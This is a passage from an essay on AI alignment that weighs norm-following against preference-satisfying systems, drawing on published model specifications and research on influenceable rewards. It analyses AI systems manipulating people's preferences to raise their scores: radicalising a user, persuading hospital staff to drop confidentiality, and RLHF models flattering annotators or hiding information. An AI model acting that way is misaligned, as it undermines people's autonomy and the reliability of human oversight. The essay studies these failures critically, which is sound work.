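Developers now write down many of the norms they want their systems to follow. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models mostly describes values and explains the reasons for them, but it also contains a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping anyone to create biological weapons. The document specifies that these constraints restrict what Claude itself does and are not goals for it to promote, so in Pettit's terms Anthropic asks Claude to honour these norms. The constraint on biological weapons, for example, does not require Claude to do whatever would prevent others from creating them.

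OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, ranks instructions by who gave them. OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by instructions from businesses that build products on its models, and then instructions from users. A user's authority to lift a rule doesn't depend on how strongly she wants it lifted. Similarly, the nurse's patient released the staff from their duty through her signature, not her private wishes.

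Neither document is a summary of people's preferences, although their developers can revise them in response to what people want. Comparisons still have a role in training, because a person or another AI system can judge which of two outputs better follows the document.

Edelman and colleagues also criticise this method, which they call "values-as-text". They object that developers write down norms without any account of what a norm is or how norms relate to values, and rely on a language model to work out what the words mean. Their example is AI moderators that ban members of minorities for using slurs those groups have reclaimed. A developer can add an exception, but other vague principles will fail in new contexts and need their own exceptions. Explaining the reasons for a rule, as Anthropic's constitution tries to do, should help with cases its authors did not foresee. But the model must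 still interpret the explanation, and to do this reliably it must have learned a great deal about what people care about.

### "Basically the same computations"

Rules need so much interpretation that one reader doubted whether learning norms is really an alternative to learning values. The reader was commenting on "What Should AI Owe To Us?", a talk Tan published online in 2022, which already argued for the role-specific norms that she and her colleagues later proposed. The commenter objected that a system which took norms literally would exploit their wording and alienate people, and argued that a norm-following system is safe because of whatever lets it understand what the norms are for. One could call that learning human values or learning the spirit of the law, the commenter wrote, because these are "basically the same computations".

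Tan agreed that literal interpretation is not enough. She proposed that a system should be uncertain about what a norm means and consider several interpretations, including that some terms of an agreement are unstated. She expected that almost every use of AI would come with implied limits, such as restrictions on seeking power, and that systems could learn these from people's behaviour and their judgements about what is acceptable. A system for managing a hospital's records could then learn what its role requires without learning everything that the staff and patients want.

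The commenter replied that human rules work only because the people who follow them share human habits, morals and limitations, and that the same rules would probably fail in a society of octopuses, even if the octopuses studied humans carefully. Tan thought this would become a serious problem mainly if AI systems came to run most of the economy. Until then, she expected them mostly to assist people in existing jobs, where current laws and norms already apply or could be extended.

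The commenter is right that the two kinds of learning overlap. A system needs information about why patients want secrecy and what counts as an emergency to decide whether a paramedic may see the fiancée's records. An agent that had learned only the text of the rule would either refuse the paramedic or find a loophole for the brother. If Tan's system must learn these purposes, some of what it learns will be about people's preferences. She can still say that it needs much less of this information than a system that has to satisfy all of those preferences, but how much less depends on how often unusual cases come up in its role.

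*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, by Tenenbaum, Goodman and colleagues, proposes that AI systems approximate the agreements that rational parties would reach. Real agreement among many people is slow and expensive, so a system would use heuristics that save effort but lose some accuracy. It would need to know a good deal about what the parties want in order to predict what they would accept. The system would therefore use preferences as evidence about an agreement, whereas a preference-matching system tries to satisfy them directly.

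Two systems could therefore learn the same facts about a hospital by the same computations but use those facts differently. One maximises how satisfied people are with the norms in force, while the other treats those norms as limits on what it may do. They behave alike as long as people's preferences stay the same.

### Changing the preference instead of keeping the norm

AI systems can help to change people's preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what happens when a system's actions affect the preferences by which people judge it. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first Bob gives this a score of −100, but after seeing them he becomes a conspiracy theorist and gives being shown more a score of 100. A system that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time will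 turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans more than two steps ahead.

The same thing can happen to a preference over norms. Suppose a hospital's AI system aims to satisfy the staff's preferences about which rules are in force. Staff who care about confidentiality value a month at 5 if the confidentiality rule is upheld and at −5 if it lapses. Staff who have stopped caring value a month without the rule at 8, because they have less paperwork. The system can uphold the rule, or let it lapse and spend the first month persuading the staff that secrecy is old-fashioned. The table gives the totals over a year.

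| Preferences used to judge each month | Uphold the rule | Change the staff's minds |
|---|---|---|
| Those the staff have at the time | 60 | −5 + 11 × 8 = 83 |
| Those they start with | 60 | −60 |
| Those they end up with | 60 | 96 |

If only the staff's preferences at the time count, persuasion gives the higher total for any plan of five months or longer. The system would satisfy a preference over norms without keeping the norm, and by December nobody on the staff would complain. The patients might complain, but adding their preferences to the total would give the system a reason to change their minds too.

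Judging by the preferences people end up with is worse still, because it ignores everyone's earlier objections. Carroll and colleagues observe that standard RLHF for language models resembles this, since annotators judge an output after reading it. A model can then get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information. A persuasive answer can convince even an annotator who applies a standard conscientiously that it meets the standard when it does not.

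Using the preferences people start with solves the problem in this hospital but creates another elsewhere. If villagers want to bar one caste from the well, a system that judges everything by their present preferences will help them keep the rule. If some villagers began to doubt the rule, the system could have a reason to dispel their doubts. Similarly, if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, a system using his initial preferences would lead him back to conspiracies whenever he lost interest.

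Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found that each either encouraged undesirable influence in some cases or was so cautious that it often permitted only inaction. One of their own proposals lets a system influence people only if the outcome is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences those people could come to have. This would stop the hospital system from talking the staff out of confidentiality, but it would also block any attempt to open the well to everyone if that was worse than inaction according to the villagers' present preferences.

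They also point out that the numbers alone do not determine whether an influence is acceptable. The figures in the table could also describe a system that persuades villagers to abandon the exclusion and enjoy living in a friendlier village. Most people would judge the two cases differently because of the norms involved and how the system changes people's minds, neither of which appears in the scores.

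Counting second-order preferences is an obvious remedy, which Ashton and Franklin recommended for recommender systems. If the nurses do not want a machine to talk them out of caring about confidentiality, the system should count that preference too. But a system that can change what they think of confidentiality may also be able to change what they think of persuasion. As long as it aims for high total preference satisfaction, it can raise the total by changing second-order preferences as well. Kanwal and Tran's scheme keeps limits on changing people outside the reward, so a higher score cannot compensate for breaking them.

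A system that follows norms is also vulnerable, because it can affect which norms are in force. If it learns the rules from what people do, as Oldenburg and Tan's agents did, breaking a rule also weakens the evidence that the rule exists. In one of their experiments, agents with limited lifespans passed norms on to newcomers by example, and the original obligations disappeared. An influential system that often ignored a norm could help create a society in which it no longer had to comply.

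Tan answers this kind of problem with a further norm about how norms may change. AI systems could point out conflicts between existing rules and propose revisions, but they would generally need the consent of the people responsible before acting on a new rule. The hospital system could then tell the staff that confidentiality causes too much paperwork, but it would have to keep protecting secrets until the hospital changed its policy. A system could still manipulate the people whose consent it needs, so it would also need limits on how it may persuade them.

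The same kind of rule can protect one person's commitments. Carroll and colleagues describe another Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food. She wanted to be bound but now wants to be released, and a record of both preferences does not settle which one the assistant should follow. If they had agreed at the start that she could cancel the arrangement with a day's notice, the assistant could refuse tonight and comply tomorrow without having to decide which preference is really hers.
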